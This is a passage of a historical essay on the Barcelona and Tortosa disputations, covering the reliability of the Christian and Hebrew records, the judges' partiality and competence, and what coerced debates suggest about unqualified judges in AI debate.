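When Nahmanides said he did not believe the story about the ox, Christiani cried out that he was denying the Jews' own books. At the following session, before a crowd of Jews and Christians, Nahmanides answered that Jews had three kinds of books. They believed the Bible completely, and they believed the Talmud where it explained the commandments. The third kind was midrash, collections of rabbinic interpretation that contain much aggadah. He compared it to a bishop's sermon that a listener writes down, and said that people were free to believe it but did no harm if they did not.

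The Latin report confirms that he said something like this but presents it as a rout. In its account, Nahmanides cannot explain the passages and declares that he does not believe them, because they are sermons in which the Jews' teachers "often lied" to encourage the people. The report adds that the passages came from ancient and authentic Jewish books, and that Nahmanides had therefore condemned his own side's teachers and scriptures. Both reports contain the comparison with sermons, so he very probably made it. A preacher may tell a story without vouching for it as history, but the Latin report calls this lying.

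James could not check the claim by looking at the quoted passage, because the dispute was about how much authority the passage had. Nahmanides knew the answer better than anyone else in the room, but he also had the most to gain from it. Rejecting the passage just after his opponent had quoted it would look evasive even if Nahmanides was right.

The king could still have tested Nahmanides by asking him for a general rule before Christiani quoted anything else, then checking whether he kept to it. A royal official could also have separately questioned some of the many other learned Jews who, according to the Latin report, were present. Writings from before the dispute would have been even better evidence. Rabbi Judah had already drawn a similar distinction at Paris, so Nahmanides did not invent it to escape from Christiani, although he may have drawn it more sharply than he would have among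 Jews.

Historians disagree about how sincere he was. Martin Cohen thought the answer contradicted what Nahmanides must have believed as a follower of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, and that Christiani had cornered him. Marvin Fox replied that Nahmanides often disagrees with earlier rabbis in his commentary on the Torah, the first five books of the Bible. Taubes reviews this debate in *In Denial* (2020). In Tinson's summary, Nahmanides rejected some aggadic interpretations and took others very seriously, so a general label for his view doesn't help much. Taubes thinks Nahmanides was giving ordinary Jews a way to answer friars who quoted familiar texts at them in sermons they were forced to attend.

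James did not have to settle any of this to judge the argument about the ox story. If the story was true, Jesus was not the Messiah, and if it was false, it proved nothing. Nahmanides could reject the story and argue from it without contradicting himself.

The authority of aggadah mattered more when the speakers turned to Isaiah 53, in which a servant of God suffers and dies. Nahmanides said the chapter was really about the people of Israel. He admitted that rabbis had applied it to the Messiah in aggadah, but insisted that no Jewish book described the death of "the messiah, the descendant of David" at his enemies' hands. His wording was careful, because the Talmud also mentions a Messiah descended from Joseph, who is killed. A king who had never heard of this second Messiah would not have noticed the qualification.

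A single passage could have refuted Nahmanides's claim. The Latin report says that "many authoritative texts" proved him wrong, but quotes none of them. It also says he was forced to admit that the chapter was about Christ. In the Hebrew report, he offers to explain the chapter line by line, but the Christians do not want to hear him.

### The king's remark and the king's seal

According to the Hebrew report, James ended the disputation by telling Nahmanides, "I have never seen a man whose case is wrong argue it as well". The Latin report has no such compliment. In its version, Jews and Christians insult Nahmanides, and he refuses to answer any more questions. He then promises to defend his faith before a smaller audience, but flees in secret while the king is out of the city.

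Below this, James confirms under his seal that everything described took place in his presence. That cannot be true of the flight, which the report itself says happened while he was away. Either he did not read the text closely or the sentence was standard wording. James was also vouching for what people said and did, which is not quite the same as ruling on who was right. No formal verdict survives. The University of California Press, describing Chazan's book on the disputation, calls the event "ultimately indecisive".

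If James did make the remark, he thought Nahmanides had defended a wrong case better than anyone else he had heard, so eloquence did not decide his judgment. He also mentioned no argument of Christiani's that had persuaded him. The simplest explanation is that he believed Nahmanides was wrong before the debate began, and nothing he heard changed his mind.

This need not mean he was unreasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that James began 99.9 per cent sure that the Messiah had come, and then heard arguments that were ten times as likely to be available if the Jews were right than if they were wrong. His odds should fall from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, which would leave him 99 per cent sure. He could learn from the debate, admire the speaker and still give the same answer as before, so an outsider could learn almost nothing about the arguments from his answer.

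The remark is open to doubt, because Nahmanides had an obvious motive to report a king's praise. Hames (2014), in *Fear God, my son, and King*, shows that the Hebrew report presents Nahmanides and James as near equals who set the agenda together, with the friars in a lesser role. The compliment fits that portrait well. But the less flattering half of the remark, that James thought Nahmanides wrong, agrees with everything else known about the king's views. James sealed the Latin report, and within weeks he was helping the friars preach to Jews.

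### The synagogue, the censors and the exile

The last pages of Nahmanides's Hebrew report, translated as *The Barcelona Synagogue, 1263* (under the name ben Nahman), cover the days after the debate. On the following Sabbath, James came to the synagogue and preached at length that Jesus was the Messiah. Nahmanides replied that the king's words were noble but that he could not call them true. Jesus himself had told the Jews of his own time the same thing and failed to convince them, and Nahmanides asked why their descendants should believe a king who knew of these events only from distant reports. The next day, he writes, James gave him three hundred dinars and sent him home in peace.

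In February 1265 the king did owe "the Jewish master of Girona" three hundred *solidi*, or shillings, from an earlier grant. Riera i Sans thinks this may be the same money, but doubts that James handed it over in person, since medieval kings did not carry such sums and normally paid by written warrant. The document recording the debt gives no reason for the grant. James had also given Nahmanides gold in 1258 and a mill in 1260, so the payment need not have been a reward for his performance. But these years of royal favour also make it seem unlikely that Nahmanides fled from the king in secret.

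James soon gave the friars much of what they wanted. Caputo and Clarke's *Debating Truth* lists four royal letters from the end of August 1263. On the 26th he allowed the Dominicans to compel Jews to attend sermons, on the 28th he called for the burning of a book by the philosopher Maimonides, and on the 29th he instructed Jewish communities to attend Christiani's preaching. On the 30th he limited the friars' power to compel them. According to the Encyclopedia Judaica, he also ordered Jews to erase passages insulting Jesus or Mary from their copies of the Talmud. Those who failed to do so would be fined, and their uncensored books would be burned. This was milder than the destruction at Paris, but it came only a month after a debate in which the Christian speaker had relied on the Talmud as an authority.

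Nahmanides wrote an account of the disputation and gave a copy to the bishop of Girona. In April 1265 he had to answer for it before the king. Four Dominicans, including Christiani and Raymond of Penyafort, accused him of insulting Christ and the Catholic faith, both in the debate and in the book. Raymond had himself granted Nahmanides freedom of speech. Nahmanides replied that he had spoken with permission and had written the book because the bishop asked him to.

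James consulted the bishop of Barcelona, other clergy and several lawyers. He accepted that Nahmanides had received permission, but still proposed to exile him for two years and burn the book. The friars rejected this sentence. James then ruled that Nahmanides would have to answer the charges only before the king in person, and gave him a safe-conduct, with a penalty of five hundred gold coins for anyone who violated it. The Latin text contains neither the fine nor the acquittal that Bianchi describes. Riera i Sans reads the ruling as a suspension that the king could have lifted at any time.

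James's permission had protected Nahmanides while he was speaking, but not once he had written his arguments down. Berger (1995), in *The Barcelona Disputation*, thinks Nahmanides' book made a prosecution politically possible, since James had never approved its publication. A speaker who knew this could happen would have had good reason to hold back his best arguments or keep no record of them.

In about 1266 Pope Clement IV urged James to punish the man who had written about the debate. By 1267 Nahmanides had left for the Holy Land, where he died about three years later. Tinson believes the pope's letters brought about his expulsion. Riera i Sans is more cautious, because no document shows whether James ever passed the sentence of exile.

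### How far to trust the two reports

The Latin report is the earlier of the two. A copy existed by 27 September 1263, about two months after the debate, while the University of Texas at Austin dates the Hebrew account to late 1264 or early 1265. The Latin report could still be partisan. Tinson mentions a court notary and Christiani himself as possible authors, and if Christiani wrote it, the report that James sealed was one speaker's account of his own victory.

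Both authors show their opponent falling silent, and the Latin author treats silence as proof. He writes that Nahmanides had once accepted the Trinity, the Christian doctrine that God is three persons in one, as Christiani explained it in Girona. When somebody repeated this before the king, Nahmanides did not contradict it, "and thus by remaining silent he conceded". In the Hebrew report, Raymond makes a similar claim in the synagogue and Nahmanides answers it. He had agreed that God has wisdom, will and power, but had denied that this made God three. If attributes were counted that way, he said, life would have to be counted too, and God would be five. The two versions probably go back to the same conversation, in which Nahmanides agreed with part of what Christiani said. His silence before the king, if it happened, was weak evidence, since denying the Trinity aloud could have counted as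 blasphemy.

Historians' main disagreements include how boldly Nahmanides spoke. Chazan argued that if he had been as blunt as he claims, the Latin author would have accused him of blasphemy. Berger replies that the Latin author wanted him to look ineffective and had no reason to draw attention to his aggression. Accusing him would also have been awkward because the king had given him permission to speak. Hyam Maccoby thought he must have been bold, because otherwise the Dominicans would not have tried so hard to have him punished. The prosecution suggests that something in the debate or the book offended them, but it doesn't show which.

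The authorship of the Hebrew report is also uncertain. The document of 1265 proves that "Bonastruc de Porta", the Jewish master of Girona, wrote a book about the disputation, and Riera i Sans shows convincingly that this was Nahmanides's everyday Catalan name. But the bishop of Girona probably could not read Hebrew, so his copy, now lost, may have been in Latin or Catalan. Riera i Sans had earlier argued that the surviving Hebrew text was written in the fourteenth or fifteenth century.

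Bianchi collects evidence that the Hebrew text was written before the fifteenth century. A manuscript from about 1300 contains a fragment of it. In the 1280s, Jews on Majorca told a Genoese merchant that they had a written account of a debate from King James's time and had sent copies all over the world. A Portuguese work of 1333 mentions a Jewish book about the debate between Friar Paul and the rabbi of Girona. This evidence makes a fifteenth-century invention very unlikely, and Nahmanides remains the most probable author. It does not show that the Hebrew text matches the bishop's copy, or that either accurately reports what Nahmanides said. Berger assumes that Nahmanides left the sharp opening paragraph out of the bishop's version.

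Bianchi calls the result "fact-ion", a mixture of fact and fiction. He points out that the author chooses verbs that show Christiani losing control while Nahmanides stays cheerful, and he thinks the text conceals how much trouble the argument about aggadah caused Nahmanides. The text also served as a handbook for Jews who might face the same arguments from other friars.

The record of the Tortosa disputation, 150 years later, counts against the Hebrew report on the point that mattered most to the friars. According to that record, when the rabbis heard the midrash passage Christiani had used, they said no Jew could deny it, because the master of Girona had affirmed it. In the Hebrew report, he says he does not believe the story. Riera i Sans suggests that this contradiction may support those who doubt the report is authentic. But the rabbis at Tortosa were also speaking under pressure, and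 they may have known the Barcelona debate only through the Christian version.

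## Tortosa, 1413–14: when the judge had called the debate to win it

The third disputation ran from February 1413 to November 1414 and took 69 sessions. By then the Jews of Aragon and Catalonia were in a much weaker position than in Nahmanides's time. Mobs had attacked their communities in 1391, and the Dominican preacher Vicente Ferrer was now converting Jews across the region. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia article *Benedict XIII. (Pedro de Luna)*, Benedict, one of three men then claiming to be pope, hoped to repair his reputation by converting the Jews en masse. Pacios Lopez (1957), in *La Disputa de Tortosa*, credits him with long-standing missionary zeal. On either account, he wanted a particular result before the debate began.

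Gerónimo de Santa Fe, the pope's physician, argued the Christian case. He had been Joshua ha-Lorki, a learned Jew of Alcañiz in Aragon, until his conversion in 1411 or 1412. Years earlier he had written to another convert, the future bishop Pablo de Santa María, to ask how Jesus could be the Messiah when he had not reigned as a king, gathered the exiled Jews or brought peace, as the Messiah was supposed to do. Pacios Lopez points out that the rabbis at Tortosa put the same objections to Gerónimo, who had spent some twenty years finding answers that satisfied him.

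In August 1412 Gerónimo presented his proofs to a group of rabbis, who asked for time before they answered. Benedict then had him write the arguments down for them, according to *The Anti-Jewish Bookcase at the Time of Benedict XIII* (Fidora and Lampurlanés Farré, 2025). In November the pope ordered the Jewish communities to send scholars to his court. The communities tried to escape the summons with money and arguments, but he insisted. The delegates at least knew in advance what Gerónimo would argue.

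### What the pope said the meeting was for

Papal notaries kept a Latin record of all 69 sessions. The Jewish sources are a Hebrew letter covering only the first few days and a longer account that Solomon ibn Verga wrote about a century later. Bianchi (2020), in *The Hebrew Sources of Tortosa's Disputation*, compares all three and finds the letter much more reliable than Ibn Verga, who turned Benedict into a courteous host and gave many of the best speeches to a man whom neither of the other records mentions.

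According to the letter, Benedict told the delegates on the first day that the truth of Christianity was not open to discussion. The purpose was to prove from the Talmud that the Messiah had already come. The next day Gerónimo said that this was a demonstration, not a disputation, and the Latin record often calls it an *informacio*, or instruction. Jewish Virtual Library's *Disputation of Tortosa* adds that Benedict had earlier promised the Jews something different. The friars at Barcelona had also put Christianity beyond dispute, but they were not the judges. At Tortosa, Benedict announced the conclusion and would also decide whether Gerónimo had proved it.

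Gerónimo based his opening speech on a passage from Isaiah in which God invites Israel to reason with him and warns that those who refuse will die by the sword. Gerónimo explained that he meant a spiritual sword.

The delegates could argue about what a passage meant and whether they had to believe it, and some were blunt. In the Latin record, the philosopher Joseph Albo says angrily that he would not think himself a worse Jew even if someone proved that the Messiah had come. But Jewish Virtual Library reports that Gerónimo accused delegates of heresy against their own religion and threatened them with the Inquisition. Benedict scolded those whose answers displeased him, and Gerónimo always had the last word.

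### What Benedict could check

Benedict was better prepared than King James had been. As a cardinal he had debated with a rabbi at Pamplona, and he owned two copies of the *Pugio fidei* ("Dagger of Faith"), in which the thirteenth-century Dominican Ramon Martí collected rabbinic passages useful to Christians. He therefore knew the controversy well, though mostly from the Christian side.

The procedure was quite good at showing whether a quotation existed. On the fourth day the delegate Astruc ha-Levi examined an old sheet and confirmed that it contained a passage Gerónimo had cited. *La Disputa de Tortosa*, an unsigned Spanish summary of Pacios Lopez's book with the same title, counts seven rabbinic texts that Gerónimo used to argue that the Messiah had come. The rabbis checked them and accepted all except one text and part of another, which they could not find in their own copies of the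 book he named and refused to discuss. Historians still disagree about such passages. Yitzhak Baer thought Martí had forged some of them, while the Talmud scholar Saul Lieberman defended him.

Benedict had less independent help with what the words meant. The delegates argued that *ad*, a Hebrew word in Jacob's promise about the sceptre, could mean "forever" as well as "until". The theologian Sancho Porta, who sometimes presided in the pope's absence, and a convert named García Álvarez de Alarcón examined the question and confirmed Gerónimo's reading. Benedict had consulted someone who knew Hebrew, but neither adviser was one that both sides had reason to trust.

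After nine sessions Benedict ordered the two sides to argue in writing. Later in 1413 three notaries corrected the record of the first 45 sessions in front of Gerónimo and eight Jews chosen by the delegates. Neither Paris nor Barcelona left a record that both sides had reviewed. Baer still suspected the notary of mistakes or bias. Pacios Lopez, who openly favours the Christian side, replies that the rabbis who later worked from copies never complained of falsification. They did complain about other things, so their silence on this point is some evidence against it. The record is thinner for the spoken exchanges that continued alongside the written ones. Benedict may also have read the Jewish papers only in translation, since a Vatican document shows that his court paid a Spanish cleric to translate Hebrew texts into Latin.

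### The six thousand years

On 8 February 1413 Gerónimo quoted a saying that appears twice in the Talmud. It divides the world's six thousand years into two thousand of chaos, two thousand of the Law and two thousand of the Messiah. In the Jewish calendar, which counts from the creation, it was the year 5173. The days of the Messiah should have begun in the year 4000, so Gerónimo concluded that the Messiah had come.

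Zerahiah ha-Levi of Zaragoza began with the conditions for the Messiah's coming. Benedict pressed him to explain the saying itself, and he answered that Israel's sins had prevented the Messiah from arriving. His answer had a basis in the passage, which in Bianchi's translation goes on to say that the Messiah did not come because of "our faults". Gerónimo replied that only part of the passage went back to the school of the prophet Elijah. Two days later he was still arguing that the words "the Messiah has not yet come" did not belong to the Talmud.

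In the Hebrew letter, Zerahiah compares the last two thousand years to the rainy season, when rain may fall at any time. He says the Messiah may come at any time in those years, depending on whether Israel repents. The Latin record adds answers from two other delegates. Solomon Isaac expected the Messiah at the end of the period. Astruc took the numbers as symbols of philosophical questions, such as whether the world had a beginning. Gerónimo insisted on the plain meaning. He argued that Noah lived 950 years, as the Bible says, and that the Talmud's numbers are true in the same way.

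Zerahiah's answer was enough, because the delegates only had to show that a Jew could accept the saying without accepting Gerónimo's conclusion. Its weakness was that nobody could prove it wrong before the year 6000, which falls in AD 2240. Three delegates had also now given three different answers, and a listener could easily have concluded that none of them had a good one.

Benedict could have tested Gerónimo's argument without knowing Hebrew. He could have had somebody translate the whole passage and asked why Jews had to believe the first half but not the second. He could also have checked the dates. By the Jewish reckoning that Ibn Verga gives, the Temple fell in the year 3828. The year 4000 was 172 years later, in about AD 240, when Jesus had been dead for two centuries.

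Gerónimo's next two proofs also dated the Messiah too late to be Jesus. On 9 February he cited a saying that the world would last at least 85 jubilees, or periods of fifty years, and that the son of David would come in the last one. Mattathias ha-Yitzhari, another delegate from Zaragoza, objected that this came to 4,250 years after creation, or about AD 490, which did not fit Jesus. On 10 February Gerónimo used the story of the ox and the Arab, as Christiani had at Barcelona. That story puts the Messiah's birth in AD 70. The three texts, read as literally as Gerónimo wanted, gave three different dates for the Messiah, all after the crucifixion.

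He answered that he was proving only that the Messiah had come, not yet who he was. The royal judge at Barcelona had made the same distinction, and in the Latin record Benedict approves of it. One can reasonably prove a claim in stages, but the stages have to be consistent. Here the texts used to prove that the Messiah had come ruled out his being Jesus.

### Did Jews have to believe these sayings?

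The delegates' best general defence was that aggadah did not bind them, but they were not consistent about it. Pacios Lopez finds that they first accepted the authority of the quoted texts, then rejected it and later accepted it again. On 17 February 1414, a year into the disputation, they stated that only the part of the Talmud explaining the commandments, and not aggadah, belonged to the oral law that God gave to Moses.

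Gerónimo replied with a syllogism, which Fidora and Lampurlanés Farré print from the Latin record: whatever the rabbis said is oral law; the rabbis of the Talmud said the aggadah he had quoted; therefore this aggadah is oral law. The argument is valid, and anyone who could read the books could check the second premise, but the delegates denied the first. Gerónimo said that a Rabbi Joshua had proved it. If Rabbi Joshua's saying was itself aggadah, it could not settle whether aggadah was binding, and Benedict could have raised this problem without having read any of the Talmud.

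The delegates were in trouble whichever answer they gave. If they said they had to believe the sayings, Gerónimo could cite them as proof that the Messiah had come. If they said they did not, he said they were unbelievers by the standards of their own religion and ought to stand trial for it. So an observer who knew only that Gerónimo had won would have learned very little about who was right.

### Winning by going on longer

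Benedict gave the delegates as much time as they asked for to prepare written replies, but for most of them this meant longer away from the families and communities they had left to come to court. Ferrer and others were preaching in those communities while their leading scholars were away. By January 1414, according to Jewish Virtual Library, most of the delegates wanted to withdraw. Only Zerahiah, Mattathias and Astruc submitted further papers on the Messiah.

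In February Astruc told the court that the delegates' ignorance came partly from worry about their families and communities, and partly from poor living conditions and a severe lack of food. Gerónimo, who had told them in an earlier session that men of their learning could not plead ignorance, answered that they were the greatest and wisest living masters of their faith. A hungry scholar's failure to answer is weak evidence that no answer exists, but a listener who believed these were the best Jewish scholars alive might conclude that no Jew could answer Gerónimo.

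The delegates also had to answer the same points repeatedly. The written sessions went back over the arguments of the first two weeks, and in early 1414 Astruc was still discussing the saying about the six thousand years, which he called a mere opinion. He complained that Gerónimo's summary contained arguments missing from the written record. Repetition took more effort from the delegates than from Gerónimo, because he could repeat a claim in a sentence, while a delegate who did not answer it seemed to have accepted it.

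Repetition could also turn a qualified statement into a concession. On 10 February 1413 Mattathias admitted that, according to the ox story, the Messiah had been born on the day the Temple fell, but added that his coming depended on Israel's merits. In May Gerónimo told the rabbis that they had conceded on 11 February, before more than two thousand witnesses, that the Messiah had come. In December the notaries recorded a further claim, that some Jews had sworn on a scroll of the Law that he was already born. Bianchi finds it odd that the notaries had not recorded such an oath on the day, and no Hebrew source mentions it.

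In the spring of 1414 the disputation turned to the "errors" of the Talmud, much as at Paris. Gerónimo presented his accusations, and the rabbis gave no answer for more than two months. On 15 June he demanded one and gave them a shorter list of accusations, including mistakes about God, insults against Jesus and hatred of Christians. In July the rabbis replied that they did not know how to explain the passages. They said that the sages who wrote them had been holy and learned, so there had to be a good explanation, and that the Talmud should not suffer for the delegates' ignorance.

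The rabbis were right that a book is not false just because its defenders cannot explain it. But anyone could say the same in defence of any book, so Benedict could hardly accept it as an answer to a specific charge. According to the *La Disputa de Tortosa* summary, the rabbis did not challenge the authenticity of any of these quotations. Some of the passages may have been hard to defend before a Christian court, even for someone well fed and free to speak.

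### Astruc's statement and the two who refused to join it

In September Gerónimo attacked this reply by citing passages that he said showed the sages were ignorant and guilty of all seven deadly sins. At the 67th session Astruc handed in a paper saying that he gave no credence to the passages Gerónimo had quoted. All the other rabbis joined him except Zerahiah and Albo. By the next session, according to the summary, these two had decided that defending the Talmud by themselves was too difficult, and they joined him too. Jewish Virtual Library also names them as the two exceptions but does not mention that they later joined him.

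The surviving evidence does not show whether anyone refuted them. Albo had submitted a written defence of the Talmud, and Andreu Bertran, a convert who served as the pope's almoner, spent two sessions answering it, but the notaries recorded neither the defence nor the reply. The two men may have run out of arguments, or they may only have been tired and short of allies.

According to the summary, Astruc rejected only the passages that Gerónimo had cited, and with several reservations, though some accounts say that he rejected all aggadah. The summary still treats his paper as an admission that the Talmud was not divine revelation. That would follow if Jews had to regard every statement in the Talmud as revealed, but the delegates had denied this in February, as Nahmanides had in 1263. The delegates' new concession was to give up particular passages that they had said in July must have a good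 meaning.

Astruc's paper also weakened Gerónimo's first set of arguments, because a Jew who could refuse to believe the embarrassing passages in the Talmud could also refuse to believe the saying about the six thousand years. Benedict had some reason not to mind. The disputation was meant, according to the summary, to remove the main obstacles to conversion, and a Jew who no longer trusted the Talmud did not need a proof taken from it.

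### The bull of 1415

On 11 May 1415 Benedict issued the bull *Etsi doctoris gentium*, which condemned the Talmud as blasphemous and heretical. It banned people from owning or using the book, in public or in private. Benedict cited as precedent the orders of Gregory IX and Innocent IV to burn the Talmud, but did not follow Innocent's later, more tolerant policy.

The bull also required three sermons a year wherever Jews lived, with material taken from the record of the disputation. Other Jews would now hear Gerónimo's arguments from preachers but, unlike the Jewish speakers at Tortosa, would not be able to answer.

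### The conversions

The Latin record notes ten conversions at the twelfth session, or thirty people including wives and relatives, and thirteen at the fourteenth. Bianchi gives much larger figures, with about 3,000 Jews asking for baptism at Tortosa and a "conservative estimate" of around 20,000 across the Catalan and Aragonese communities. My Jewish Learning says that hundreds had converted by the end of 1414. According to the *La Disputa de Tortosa* summary, even an approximate total is impossible because no official documents support one. Many Jews certainly converted, but the large figures are estimates, and they include people who converted because of Ferrer's preaching or local persecution. Ferrer's sermons had more effect than the disputation, according to the summary.

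Historians also disagree about how many of the rabbis converted. My Jewish Learning states that most of them did, and names a delegate from Calatayud whose community then refused to pay his expenses. The summary finds no sign that any of the rabbis who took an active part converted. Both could be partly right, since only eight of the twenty or so delegates are recorded as speaking. The notaries would have been glad to record a conversion by any of those eight, so the lack of one is good evidence that none converted, at least before the disputation ended.

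A conversion is evidence for an argument only if a sound argument would have produced it more often than an unsound one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound argument persuades 10 per cent of its listeners and an unsound one persuades 1 per cent. Each conversion then multiplies by ten the odds that the argument is sound. Now suppose that fear, poverty or the collapse of their community would make 20 per cent of the listeners convert whatever they heard. Then 28 per cent convert after a sound argument and about 21 per cent after an unsound one, so each conversion multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. The pressure produces more conversions but makes each one much weaker evidence about the argument.

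A person could also accept baptism to keep a home or a trade without being persuaded by Gerónimo's reasoning, and many of the Jews who converted lived far from Tortosa and had never heard the debate. The rabbis were best placed to assess his reasoning, because they had studied it for almost two years and could read his sources. But they also had the most to lose by agreeing with him, since their standing depended on their religion, so their refusal does not prove him wrong.

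## What three coerced debates can show about unqualified judges

A king or a pope had summoned the rabbis to Paris, Barcelona and Tortosa, and the judges shared the other side's religion. If the organisers had settled the results in advance, the debates were show trials, and they would be evidence about power but not about how people without expertise judge an argument.

### Were they show trials?

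Novikoff calls the Paris disputation a "show trial," and Chazan (1989) writes in *Daggers of Faith* that Donin "staged a trial" there. The Center for Online Judaic Studies warns that modern readers often mistake the public disputations for open-ended discussions of religious truth. The Jewish speakers could only respond to the Christian speakers' claims, not advance their own.

Novikoff sees Barcelona as a performance for a mainly Christian public. He suggests, from circumstantial evidence, that the Dominicans hosted one session in their own convent so that friars could learn to dispute before they went out to preach. Thibaut of Sézanne, the convert who had helped with the Paris translations, wrote a manual for such friars. He advised them to attack Jewish beliefs because this was easier than proving Christian ones. If many Jews were present, the friar should silence all but one, and let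 another speak only when the first was beaten. A friar who followed this advice on how to win would seldom have had to defend anything.

Other evidence fits a fixed result less well. Pope Gregory's letter of 1239, in the Center's *Pope Gregory IX, 1239 Papal Document*, says that no punishment would be enough "if the things asserted about the Jews" of France and elsewhere are true. Chazan reads the letter as a list of charges for others to investigate, not a conclusion. Fidora notes that Odo of Châteauroux, William of Auvergne and the university's theologians also used a two-stage procedure in another condemnation, in 1241–42, so the churchmen had not invented it for the Talmud. But an ordinary procedure can still have a fixed outcome, and a pope who writes such a letter before the hearing is not neutral. Barcelona is the hardest of the three to explain as a show trial, because organisers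 who control a result normally announce it, and no formal verdict survives.

The Church's rules suggest that arguments could sway an ignorant audience. In 1227 a council at Trier forbade uneducated clergy to dispute with Jews in front of laypeople. In 1233 Gregory banned religious disputations with Jews in Germany, in case "the simple-minded slide into a snare of error". Louis IX told his biographer that only a skilled theologian should debate with Jews, and that a layman should use his sword. Novikoff infers that such debates were happening and that officials disliked the outcomes. If power had always decided who won, the Church would have had less reason to worry about the debates.

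### Rulings that changed

Some rulings did change after Jews had argued their case. Innocent IV agreed to a review of the Talmud because the rabbis argued from a principle he already accepted, the Church's toleration of Jewish law, and he could follow that argument without Hebrew. He preferred censorship to destruction, and according to the Center's *The Roman Catholic Church—Policies—Prohibition of Blasphemy*, censorship became the usual policy in most of western Christendom for the rest of the Middle Ages. France was an exception because of Odo. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Odo (Eudes) of Châteauroux* calls him "a violent opponent of the Talmud" and reports that the pope's letter incensed him.

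King James changed his mind faster. The day after he ordered Jews to attend Christiani's preaching, he told his officials that nobody could force Jews to hear a sermon anywhere, regardless of what he had previously granted the friars. According to My Jewish Learning, he later withdrew his decree against the Talmud after Jews refuted the charges of blasphemy and persuaded him that they needed the books. He also proposed a milder sentence for Nahmanides than the friars wanted.

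A judge may change a ruling for reasons other than the arguments. Chazan says that nobody knows exactly why James reversed his order overnight. The king had a financial interest, since he taxed the Jews and had just allowed them to deduct Christiani's expenses from what they owed. Innocent is a better example of a judge responding to an argument, because his letter gives the rabbis' argument as his reason. But all these rulings concerned how to treat Jews and their books. The judges did not concede in any of them that the Messiah had not come, so the rulings only partly answer the objection.

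### Exchanging the arguments

Whether the verdict would have changed if the two sides had exchanged arguments is a more direct test. Two people defending opposite conclusions cannot literally do this, but one can imagine giving each side arguments as strong as the other's had been, with the same judge and the same penalties. If the same side still wins, the judge is following the side. For side A, the effect of the arguments is

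P(A wins | A has the stronger arguments) − P(A wins | A has the weaker arguments)

The difference between a side's chance of winning when it has the better argument and when it has the worse one is zero in a show trial and one with a perfect judge. Three Christian victories would not reveal this difference. A court that always favoured Christians would have produced them, as would a court that always followed the better argument, if the Christians had it each time. Researchers who study AI debate can measure the difference by giving the same judge many questions with known answers and having each debater defend the true answer half the time. For the disputations, only indirect evidence exists.

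In Paris, the judges asked the rabbis whether each passage was really in the Talmud. If Donin had invented his quotations, the judges might well have dropped some charges. Argument was probably much less likely to affect the decision to condemn the whole book, at least by 1248, because under Odo's rule one serious error was enough to condemn it.

At Barcelona, James gave no known ruling on the four propositions. His reported remark to Nahmanides suggests that good arguments did not change his opinion, so an exchange probably would not have changed it either.

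At Tortosa, Benedict announced the conclusion on the first day, so having the debaters swap sides would almost certainly have made no difference. The two sides did largely swap positions on how far to trust the Talmud. In 1413 Gerónimo treated stories in it as reliable evidence, and the delegates questioned whether they had to believe them. In 1414 he attacked the book for its errors, and the delegates defended the holiness and learning of its authors. Benedict favoured Gerónimo both times. Gerónimo did not necessarily contradict himself, because a book can contain both truths and errors, but an impartial judge would have asked him how to tell the true passages from the mistaken ones.

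### The six conditions

The table applies the six conditions for a trustworthy verdict to each case. The row on finding flaws covers only checkable claims.

| Condition | Paris, 1240 | Barcelona, 1263 | Tortosa, 1413–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge competent on the final small question | Broken: relied on the accuser's translations | Broken: could not check the texts | Broken: relied on his own side's advisers for Hebrew |
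| Impartial judge | Broken: churchmen judged alleged insults to their faith | Broken: king argued for one side | Broken: pope wanted conversions |
| Equal freedom to speak | Broken: rabbis were in effect defendants | Broken: Christianity was not open to dispute | Broken: Gerónimo threatened delegates with the Inquisition |
| Equal ability and access to evidence | Unknown: both sides were learned, but the king had seized the books | Met, roughly: both men had a rabbinic education | Broken: delegates were hungry and worn out |
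| Honest side can find the flaw | Unknown: Yechiel answered some charges well but got the Talmud's age wrong | Met: Nahmanides saw that the ox story's date ruled out Jesus | Met: Mattathias saw that the jubilees gave too late a date |
| Debaters cannot exploit the judge's errors | Unknown: no rulings on single charges survive | Unknown: no ruling on the arguments survives | Broken: Gerónimo passed off qualified answers as concessions |

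The first entry for Paris is a little harsh, because the churchmen were experts on whether a Latin sentence violated Christian teaching. None of the three debates ended on a single small question, so even a competent judge would have had to weigh many disputed passages at once.

AI debate theorists worry most about flaws that the honest side cannot find, but finding a flaw helps only if the judge is willing to rule on it. At Barcelona and Tortosa, the Jewish speakers found an important flaw, and finding it made no visible difference.

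### Ignorance and interest

A judge may reach a bad verdict because he knows too little or because he wants a particular result. To separate the two causes, one can imagine teaching the judge Hebrew and Aramaic while changing nothing else, and then imagine replacing him with someone equally ignorant who does not care who wins.

Judges who knew the languages and books would have avoided some mistakes. The judges at Paris could have compared the versions of the saying about killing the best of the gentiles. James might have noticed what Nahmanides's careful wording about the Messiah's death left out. Without that knowledge, even a judge with no stake in the result could make the same mistakes.

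Other failures would have happened however much the judges had been taught. Odo understood Yechiel's defence of the law about Molech and preached against it. Benedict needed only arithmetic to see that Gerónimo's first three proofs dated the Messiah after the crucifixion. Teaching the judges languages would not have lifted the ban on criticising Christianity.

The judges relied on Donin's translations partly out of ignorance and partly out of partiality. They needed a translator because they could not read the Talmud, but they did not have to depend on the accuser. An impartial judge who knew he could not read it could have let the rabbis choose passages too. Ignorance did more damage in these cases because the judges had little reason to make up for it.

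Only the failures caused by ignorance carry over to an impartial but unqualified judge of AI debate. Failures caused by honest prior beliefs, such as James's, are harder to classify, because a judge of AI debate can also be too sure of what he already believes. The other failures become relevant when the judge works for a company that wants to release the AI system, because he then has an interest in the result.

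### Few cases and partisan records

Three disputations are a small sample, and they are not independent. Gerónimo reused material from Barcelona. Harvey Hames, whose view Fidora reports but does not share, thinks the Hebrew account of Paris was reshaped in the light of Barcelona when Christiani was about to dispute with the Jews of Paris, around 1269. If Hames is right, some of the resemblance between the two debates comes from that reshaping.

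These three debates are also an unusual sample. They became famous because rulers convened them and people on both sides wrote about them. At the time, the Church was trying to stop less controlled debates. Peter of Cornwall, the prior of a London monastery, described one of these less controlled debates in about 1208. He and a Jew named Symon agreed to hear each other out, without shouting or wanting to win. Symon later became a Christian and a canon alongside Peter. The conditions sound much better than at Tortosa, but the debate had no judge, and Peter, who won, wrote the only account.

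The records of the three cases are mostly partisan too. Nobody can calculate how often the judges were right, because the main question has no agreed answer. The cases can show how a judge came to accept a false date or a misleading quotation, but not how often an impartial judge would do so.

### Ramon Llull's alternative

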